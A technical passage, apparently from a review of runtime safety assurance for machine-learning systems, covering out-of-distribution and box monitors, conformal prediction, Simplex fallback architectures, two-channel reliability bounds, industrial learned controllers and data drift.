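In an invented example, a detector has only two features. In one cluster of correct detections, the first feature ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1. In another cluster, they range from 7 to 9 and from 3 to 4. A new detection with the values 4 and 0.5 falls inside the first cluster's box. A detection with the values 4 and 3.5 falls inside neither box, although each value occurred in some correct detection. A single box around all the data would accept it, which is why the designers form clusters first.

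Guérin and colleagues recommend the second step because a few misclassified images can make a box much larger. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers. Across 54 tests, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 per cent.

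A strict box rejects a detection if even one of hundreds of features is slightly too high. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that tolerates a fixed number of violations, such as two. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of violations to compute a score. Its monitor counts how many features fall outside each box for the predicted class and takes the lowest count as the score. An engineer decides how high a score is acceptable.

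AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For a model with ten classes of object, AUROC was 94.5 per cent when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the familiar ones and 90.7 per cent when they were similar. For a model with a hundred classes, the figures were 88.0 and 77.5 per cent. These tests measured how well the score detects unfamiliar pictures, not how many wrong answers it would catch.

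Box monitors of this kind are particularly weak with object detectors because they check only the detections that the model reports. If the model misses a person, the monitor has nothing to check. The absence of a runway is suspicious in itself on a landing approach, but an empty picture of a freight yard is normal, so a lack of detections there does not suggest an error.

A second and third detector can cover part of this gap. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a check for automated vehicles in which a majority of independent perception models must confirm each object inside a safety zone around the vehicle. The monitor raises a flag if the models' outputs differ by more than the hazard analysis allows. Limiting the check to this zone avoids needless alarms from distant objects and adjacent lanes. However, if every model misses the same person, their outputs agree and the monitor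 raises no flag. Models trained on similar images may well share such failures.

### Confidence thresholds

Many classifiers use the softmax formula, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), to convert the raw score z_k for each possible answer into a confidence p_k, so that the confidences add up to 1. The simplest out-of-model-scope monitor rejects an answer if the highest confidence is below a threshold.

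The formula has no option for "none of these". Suppose a model that can label pictures only as cat or dog gives a picture a raw score of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The confidence in "cat" is then 95 per cent, even if the picture shows a frog. The formula therefore does not give the engineers in Heyn and colleagues' study the link they were missing between confidence and the chance of an error.

Object detectors also use a confidence threshold to decide which detections to report. Dario and colleagues set theirs at 0.695, the value that gave the best balance between precision and recall. A higher threshold would remove more false runways but would also discard more real ones.

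### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Dario and colleagues list it among the out-of-model-scope methods but did not test it. For a runway detector, engineers could take n labelled pictures not used in training and measure how many pixels the predicted rectangle in each must grow on every side to enclose the whole runway. They would sort these n errors from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable failure rate α, and pick the error in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In operation, the system would enlarge every predicted rectangle by that many pixels on every side.

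With 99 pictures and a failure rate of 10 per cent, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 pixels, every rectangle grows by 6 pixels on each side. The coverage guarantee then reads:

P(the enlarged rectangle contains the runway) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 99 old pictures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new picture's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in at least 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but with a larger margin. If the detector finds no runway in more than a tenth of the pictures, no margin is large enough. In classification, the method returns a set of labels, and a monitor can reject the picture if the set contains more than one.

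The guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage of 90 per cent can mean 95 per cent in clear light and 50 per cent at dusk. The guarantee also does not carry over to the images that a monitor accepts, because they are no longer a random sample.

Exchangeability is hard to defend. It fails when the weather, the camera or the site changes, which are the changes a monitor is supposed to detect. It can also fail from the start, because pictures of one runway resemble each other. The 1,458 validation images used by Dario and colleagues show only five runways. An engineer who wants a guarantee for a new runway has to treat the runways as the exchangeable units, with one error for each. With five runways, the guaranteed coverage can be at most five sixths, or 83 per cent.

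High coverage requires a lot of data. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, an engineer would need at least 999,999 exchangeable examples.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compare monitors using three measures. In the formulas, n is the number of test images, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to image i, yᵢ is the true answer, and m(xᵢ) is 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

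- Safety gain: SG = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]
- Residual hazard: RH = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0]
- Availability cost: AC = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]

Safety gain is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its answer. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate.

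The detector was a small, fast network called YOLOv5-n. A public collection called LARD supplied 12,212 synthetic training images, and the team kept the 7,868 that lay inside the ODD. It trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used the images of the other five runways for validation. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images outside the ODD. The team counted an answer as wrong if the model missed the runway or reported a false one. A reported rectangle counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true one was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together.

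By this standard the model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. This is slightly inconsistent with the published recall of 78.1 per cent, which implies an error rate of at least 21.9 per cent because every image contains one runway. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
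|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
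| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors and cut the residual hazard to 10.5 per cent. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The last column makes the result look even weaker. The three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the images, yet the model was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the rest, compared with 20.2 per cent with no monitor. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have achieved a safety gain of about 8.2 per cent, compared with the actual 9.7. Most of the fall in residual hazard therefore came from using the model less often. The box monitor was the most selective, because the model was wrong on 38 per cent of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22 per cent for each of the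 others.

The monitors' separate safety gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But monitors that rejected images independently, even at random, would produce almost the same sum. In the ODD monitor's favour, it is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the safety case covers. When it rejects a correct answer outside those conditions, this counts as a loss of availability, even though the safety case gives no grounds for relying on that answer.

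In a second experiment the team spoiled the test images with excessive brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not notice. These are the results at medium strength:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Residual hazard, out-of-distribution monitor | Its availability cost | Residual hazard, box monitor | Its availability cost |
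|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 9.0% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Noise | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |

The out-of-distribution monitor removed nearly all the hazard from brightness, defocus blur and noise by rejecting nearly every such image. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. The monitor rejected only about 19 per cent of images with frosted blur, the same share as in the clean test set, although the model's error rate had almost doubled.

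The box monitor did badly throughout. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images, and the box monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of that. One possible reason is that noise makes the model miss the runway altogether, leaving the monitor no detection to check. The researchers recommend running the monitors in series. The ODD and out-of-distribution checks come first, since they do not need the model's output, and the box monitor then checks the images they accept. The system needs a fallback whenever a monitor rejects an image, and in heavy noise it would need one continuously.

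### Monitors that learn when a model fails

The monitors in the runway experiment use rules or ranges that designers derived from good examples. Another approach is to train a second model to recognise where the first one fails. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of speed-limit signs. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur to make 25 versions of a set of 4,110 pictures. The classifier was at least 70 per cent accurate on 15 versions, between 40 and 70 per cent on seven, and below 40 per cent on three. They then trained a second network to predict which of these three accuracy bands a single picture belonged to. The bands correspond to normal driving, a lower top speed, and stopping or handing over to a person.

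The monitor chose the right band for 92 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 60 per cent for always choosing the top band. The researchers trained and tested it on the same two kinds of degradation, haze and blur, and their random split would have put most signs in both the training and test sets at different strengths of degradation. The monitor predicts the classifier's average accuracy in such conditions, so it cannot show whether the classifier has misread a particular sign.

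A fuzzy-logic monitor uses rules that people can read. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) recorded the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality for thousands of driving pictures, and noted which pictures a car detector failed on. Their algorithm grouped the conditions into ten overlapping clusters, each with a typical example and a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, expect reliable detection". Two clusters predicted failure, and the typical example for one of them was a clear night on a city street, with very low brightness and contrast. The researchers could add such conditions to a written ODD as exclusions and use the failure rates of the other clusters as evidence in an assurance case.

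The fuzzy monitor did little to improve safety at runtime. Its safety gain was 1.8 per cent, with a residual hazard of 39.7 per cent, though its availability cost was only 1.4 per cent. A monitor that guessed at random had a safety gain of 20.2 per cent and an availability cost of 23.6 per cent. In a second test, which counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did. They explain the low gain by saying that the detector was already working in conditions that suited it, but this is hard to reconcile with its errors on about two pictures in five. The monitor's rules seem more useful for writing an ODD than for runtime monitoring.

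*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses the error that matters most for the yard truck, missing a person. The method compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model. It uses a small network trained on tens of thousands of images, each labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in it. The network maps both sets of features into a common space, where a wide angle between them is a warning that the detector may have missed someone.

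The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the full set of 2,693 test pictures. In the pictures that the monitor accepted, with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it found 84.5 per cent. Three conventional out-of-distribution methods reached at most 65.5 per cent and separated safe pictures from unsafe ones hardly better than chance. These results, from a task close to real use, strongly support the distinction that Guérin and colleagues drew. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded pictures, in which the detector is more likely to miss someone.

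The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six new domains, most of them artistic styles such as cartoons and sketches, the average share rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 per cent on new domains as well, but their results contradict this. The monitor also has to run a second large model on every picture, and they leave the resulting delay to future work.

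In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) describe an interpretable monitor for an aircraft landing model that locates the four corners of a runway. They broke down the model's internal features into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges and markings, others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite source. The monitor treats a picture as unusable by default, and each relevant pattern it detects can only increase trust in the picture. Checking for 34 of the patterns was enough to separate pictures with a runway from pictures without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. When the monitor rejects a picture, a certification reviewer can see which patterns were missing.

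Valentin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they apply the term to pictures in which the model detects too few relevant features, whether or not its answer is wrong. The pictures in their rejected class were cropped so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. They did not test whether the monitor detects a misplaced corner when the whole runway is visible, where an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres.

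## Switching to a safe fallback

In the runway experiment, the three monitors together rejected about four pictures in ten. Whenever a picture is rejected, something else has to guide the aircraft. In run-time assurance, an unverified model controls the system as long as a verified monitor accepts its actions. When the monitor rejects an action, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

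Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which control engineers described in 1998. The computer scientist Lui Sha later summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the learner drives and the instructor steps in only to prevent an accident.

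On the yard truck, a learned planner would be the learner driver. A laser scanner, a short program and the brakes would do the instructor's job. Ten times a second, they would go through the following steps:

1. The planner proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor predicts the truck's position and speed at the next check if the truck follows the proposal.
3. The monitor calculates whether the brakes could still stop the truck in time from there.
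4. If they could, the switch passes the proposal to the motor and steering. If not, the switch discards it and applies the brakes.

The monitor allows only states from which the fallback can always keep the truck safe. These are fewer than the states in which the truck is safe at that moment. For example, a truck travelling at 10 km/h towards a person one metre away has not hit anyone, but it may be unable to stop in time. If the truck starts in the smaller set and every accepted action keeps it there, it can never leave. The proof holds only if the scanner detects the person and the brakes perform as assumed in the monitor's calculation.

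Finding the boundary of this set is the hardest part of the design. Engineers can calculate it in advance, or the computer can work out at every check which states the truck could reach in the next few moments. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace verifying the fallback in advance. The computer tests each emergency plan before relying on it and keeps the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

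A Simplex monitor checks where the proposed action would lead, whereas the box monitor on the runway detector is meant to check whether the model's answer is correct. To protect a person the model has missed, a Simplex monitor needs its own way of detecting people, which on the truck is the scanner.

### The time budget

At 10 km/h, the yard truck needs 6.5 metres to stop for someone walking towards it, even if it reacts within half a second. A Simplex monitor has to set its boundary for intervening farther out than this, because the gap between truck and person keeps shrinking until the truck brakes. The monitor checks only ten times a second, so the person may cross the boundary just after a check. Rain and dust also cause stray echoes in a laser scanner, so the designers might want three scans in a row to show an obstacle before the truck brakes.

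| What takes time | Duration | Gap closes by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 0.1 s | 0.44 m |
| Two more scans to confirm the obstacle | 0.2 s | 0.89 m |
| Processing, switching and building up brake pressure | 0.5 s | 2.22 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 1.4 s | 4.24 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | about 7.8 m |

In general, the required gap is

d = (v + w)T + v²/(2a) + wv/a

where v is the truck's speed (here 10 km/h), w the person's walking speed (6 km/h), T the total delay before braking (0.8 seconds) and a the deceleration (2 metres per second every second).

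In the invented safety argument for the truck, the detector reports people from 8 metres, which leaves 20 cm to spare. On a wet surface that limits deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the required gap grows to 9.2 metres, so the monitor would have to limit the truck to about 8.8 km/h. It would also have to reject a request for 15 km/h in an empty, dry yard, because a person could appear 8 metres away and the truck would need a gap of 12.5 metres at that speed.

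The truck travels another 44 cm for every extra tenth of a second of delay. A monitor that runs a second large vision model on each picture may catch more errors, but the truck may have to drive more slowly to allow for the extra delay.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International publishes an aviation standard for these designs, F3269. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before release that the software itself is sound. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the draft of this edition, which some of them helped to write.

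F3269 surrounds the unverified function with verified parts: an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects which output to use, and one or more recovery functions that act as the fallback. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the unverified function's job would require. If a wrong command from a learned autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the highest level. One engineer in Heyn and colleagues' study objected that this approach merely shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. The shift is deliberate, because engineers can verify a simple monitor with conventional methods.

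Designers must also show that, for every condition in which the model may operate, they have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a yard truck with a scanner only at the front would have no coverage in reverse, so the planner could not be allowed to reverse it, even if it had done so well in trials.

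The trigger threshold has to leave the recovery function enough room to work. Returning to normal operation also needs care. If the truck's switch gave control back to the planner as soon as the gap exceeded the required distance, someone standing near that distance could make the truck start and brake repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, for instance by requiring 10 metres of clear path for three seconds.

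One aim of the new edition is to let companies update the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. For the yard truck, the argument about the scanner and brakes would still hold after the planner was retrained. But the retrained planner could trigger the fallback more often, so the operator would have to count the stops again.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a suitable fallback for a truck in an open yard, but elsewhere the truck can stop on a railway crossing or block a fire exit. Hard braking can also shift its load or cause the vehicle behind to hit it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, which rolls a fighter aircraft level and pulls it up.

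Nagarajan and colleagues describe two other solutions. In an example from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a learned autopilot has a verified recovery function, and the pilot serves as a second fallback by disengaging the autopilot or taking the controls. The pilot is an effective fallback only if they notice the problem and are ready to fly. The German Aerospace Center studied an unmanned cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it crosses a virtual fence. Losing the aircraft is acceptable because the fence keeps it away from populated areas.

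In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) distinguish systems that have a safe state, such as a nuclear reactor that can shut down, from systems that must keep working. In the latter, an alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function, and another part of the larger system must compensate.

They illustrate the danger with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went through a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. When it received such values, it triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while as they tried to regain control. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty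 connection, and the reset removed information the pilots urgently needed.

### Synergistic Simplex

Unnecessary stops also make a vehicle less useful. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce them in an earlier design called Perception Simplex. In that design, a learned driving model controls a car, and a separate program looks for obstacles in the data from a lidar, using plain geometry. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height y satisfies

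y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. This condition sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of 0.05 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the program is certain to detect an object 25 cm high only from 3 metres away. On the yard truck, with its 0.8-second delay, the guarantee for such an object would hold only up to about 8 km/h, even if the object stays still.

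If the driving model misses an obstacle that the geometric program finds, the car makes a full stop. But the program has no lane information, so the car can also stop for an object beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the program use the lane boundaries that the driving model detects. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and does not respond to anything farther to the side.

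Safety standards normally keep unverified output of this kind away from the safety layer, but Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use a function's output if faults cannot spread between that function and the obstacle detector in either direction. To check this, they draw a diagram of the software with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can cause a fault in another, and confirm that no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. Lane detection meets this condition. An early processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could both hide an obstacle from the detector and mislead the monitor. They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, and leave the analysis of those functions to future work.

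Under this condition they prove that

P(unsafe behaviour | lanes correct, obstacle missed by the model) = 0

which is the same guarantee as in Perception Simplex. The proof also relies on working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run with the unprotected model and stopped in every run with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it, but Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven.

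In a separate simulator, the safety layer also reported the missed obstacle back to the planner, so the planner could choose a new path before an emergency stop became necessary. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

The gain from one run to seven is large but comes from a single staged situation, and the guarantee is narrower than it first appears. It applies only while lane detection is correct. If the model misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the monitor may wrongly conclude that the obstacle is in the next lane. Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues give formulas for the chance of unsafe behaviour when both functions fail:

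- Driving model alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Here f₁ is the chance that a lane fault alone causes unsafe behaviour, f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle alone does, and f₃ is the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 92 per cent for the model alone, 20 per cent for Perception Simplex and 56 per cent for Synergistic Simplex.

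The rate at which both functions fail together is therefore crucial, but the diagram does not show it. In the experiment, one model computed the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Two functions can meet the independence condition even if both depend on the same earlier step, because no chain of arrows runs from one to the other. A fault in that shared step, or fog in front of the camera, could disable both.

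### A checker that may be perfect

Engineers cannot calculate how much safety a second channel adds by simply multiplying the two channels' failure rates. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that their failures are not independent, because some situations are difficult for every program. If the main channel and a separately developed checker each fail once in 1,000 demands (occasions when they have to act), both are likely to fail together more often than once in a million.

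Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard demands, which is once in 10,000 and a hundred times more often than the simple product suggests. Littlewood and Rushby write the general formula as

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

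where p₁ and p₂ are the channels' failure probabilities, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. In practice, hardly anyone knows its value.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for checkers simple enough to be perfect, meaning they would never fail, however long they operated. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults, and it had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A second system was hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby asked what an assessor could conclude from a given probability that such a system has no design faults.

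Let p_A be the chance that the main channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the checker is imperfect. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect checker fails every time the main channel does. Whether the checker contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which demand happens to arrive. For given values of p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent, and

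P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the main channel has a failure probability of 0.001 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the checker is imperfect, the upper bound on the system's failure probability is 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 demands. That is within the SIL 4 range, whereas the main channel alone only just reaches SIL 3.

Both channels may also share a sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes:

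P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, which raises the bound in this example to about 0.00006. The 5 per cent is a judgement, and they concede that assessors have no experience in quantifying imperfection. An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If the main channel fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt the checker too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem for checkers that are only nearly perfect in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

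### Shared blind spots

This calculation does not work for a learned monitor. A single failure in testing disproves perfection, and all the monitors in the runway experiment accepted wrong answers. The probability that such a monitor is imperfect is therefore 100 per cent, and the bound equals the failure probability of the main channel. The monitor may still help, but an engineer has to treat it as an ordinary second channel and measure how often it fails on the same inputs as the model.

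There are good reasons to expect such overlap. If no training picture shows a person behind a sheet of plywood, neither the detector nor a monitor trained on the same pictures has learned to handle that case. A monitor that reads the detector's internal features also lacks any information the detector has discarded. Measuring the overlap requires many examples of the model's failures, and the most dangerous ones may be missing from the test data for the same reason they were missing from the training data. *GURU* (2026) cites similar experience in nuclear control, where the main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the channels differently from one another.

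Building the channels differently does not help if they share a wrong assumption. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands, but the system chose one with a fault that prevented it from sending any. Another device measured the fuel level independently and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this rule to avoid false alarms. Both the pumping and the warning failed because they relied on the same wrong assumption about what counted as a healthy computer.

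### The price of false activations

A monitor that can stop a system can also stop it for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of failure in one bound on the risk per hour:

Risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first half covers dangerous failures that the monitor misses, where c₁ is the harm from one such failure, F_A is the main channel's failure rate, and P_B1 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures. The second half covers false activations, where c₂ is the harm from one, P_B2 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes them, and F_B2 is how often they would occur if it had that fault. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of failures due to shared parts such as sensors.

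Suppose the yard truck's planner does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, causing 1,000 units of harm each time. Without a monitor, the risk is 1 unit per hour. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes it miss failures reduces this to 0.05, ignoring any parts it shares with the planner. Suppose the monitor also has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that causes a false stop every ten hours, so the expected rate is one false stop in 200 hours. If a false stop causes 1 unit of harm, the total risk is 0.055 and the monitor is well worth having. If the truck works on a railway crossing and a false stop causes 200 units, the total is 1.05, and the truck would be slightly safer without the monitor.

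A learned monitor is certain to activate the fallback unnecessarily at times. The three runway monitors rejected correct answers on 31.1 per cent of the pictures. At that rate, designers have to make the fallback safe enough to be part of normal operation.

### Cooling a data centre

Controllers for slow industrial processes have more time to respond than a truck's controller does. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the AI company DeepMind describes a learned controller for cooling Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible settings would affect energy use, and selects the best settings that satisfy the safety limits. An earlier version from 2016 only made recommendations, which the operators found too laborious to carry out by hand.

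The company lists eight safety mechanisms. The controller discards actions if it has low confidence in them. It checks the rest against limits the operators set, and the data centre's own control system checks them again against separate local limits. If the controller still breaks a limit, the system automatically switches smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules can take over the cooling, and operators can switch the AI off at any time.

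DeepMind also narrowed the range of permitted settings, which made the system safer but gave up some possible energy savings. Savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. Gamble and Gao explain the design but do not report how often the local system refused an action or the fallback took over, so their account does not measure how well the safety layers work.

### Running a distillation column

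The Japanese company Yokogawa has used a learned controller for longer, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi now owned by ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not achieved this.

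The controller learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past and live operating data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller operated the valves directly only after this review. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its permanent adoption after almost a year of tests. Steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control.

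The safety layers are separate from the learned controller. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Rules limit the controller's actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remain active. According to Yokogawa (2022), the plant's control system also works with emergency shutdown devices, and staff had planned responses to a malfunction of the AI. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

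In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and the staff hope to narrow this to 2 per cent. Yokogawa has since applied the same method to heat and steam management and to food fermentation, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

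Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. This account comes from a satisfied customer, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The model also changed over this period, since a new version started in April 2022 and the staff were later working on another. The record is good evidence that the controller does its everyday job, but it contains little evidence about the interlocks and shutdown devices, because neither company has published how often these safeguards had to act.

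## Detecting drift over weeks and months

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in how people use the system. Monitors that check one image or action at a time can miss it. Engineers detect drift by comparing many measurements from different periods, so the alarm comes days or months after the change began.

### Inputs, class frequencies and correct answers

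Let X be an input, such as a picture or a set of sensor readings, and Y the correct answer for it. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Drift can affect any of four distributions. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. P(Y) describes how often each class occurs, and P(X | Y) describes what members of a given class look like to the sensors.

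- Input change, or covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A freight yard starts a night shift, so the camera delivers more dark pictures, but a picture of a person is still a picture of a person.
- Class-frequency change, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. A chemical plant handles less toluene, so its gas detector meets toluene less often, but the gas affects the sensors as before.
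- Concept drift: P(Y | X) changes. A gas sensor loses sensitivity with age, so a reading that once meant a harmless concentration now means a dangerous one.

These names vary between papers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions, which can happen even when the true label frequencies stay the same.

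Concept drift can leave no trace in the inputs. Suppose a foundry uses a model to find weak castings in X-ray images. One casting in ten shows a faint grey patch, and 2 per cent of those castings are weak. The foundry then changes its alloy, and 20 per cent of them are weak. The patches look the same and are as common as before, so P(X) has not changed. Any alarm rule that uses only the images therefore behaves exactly as it did:

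P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

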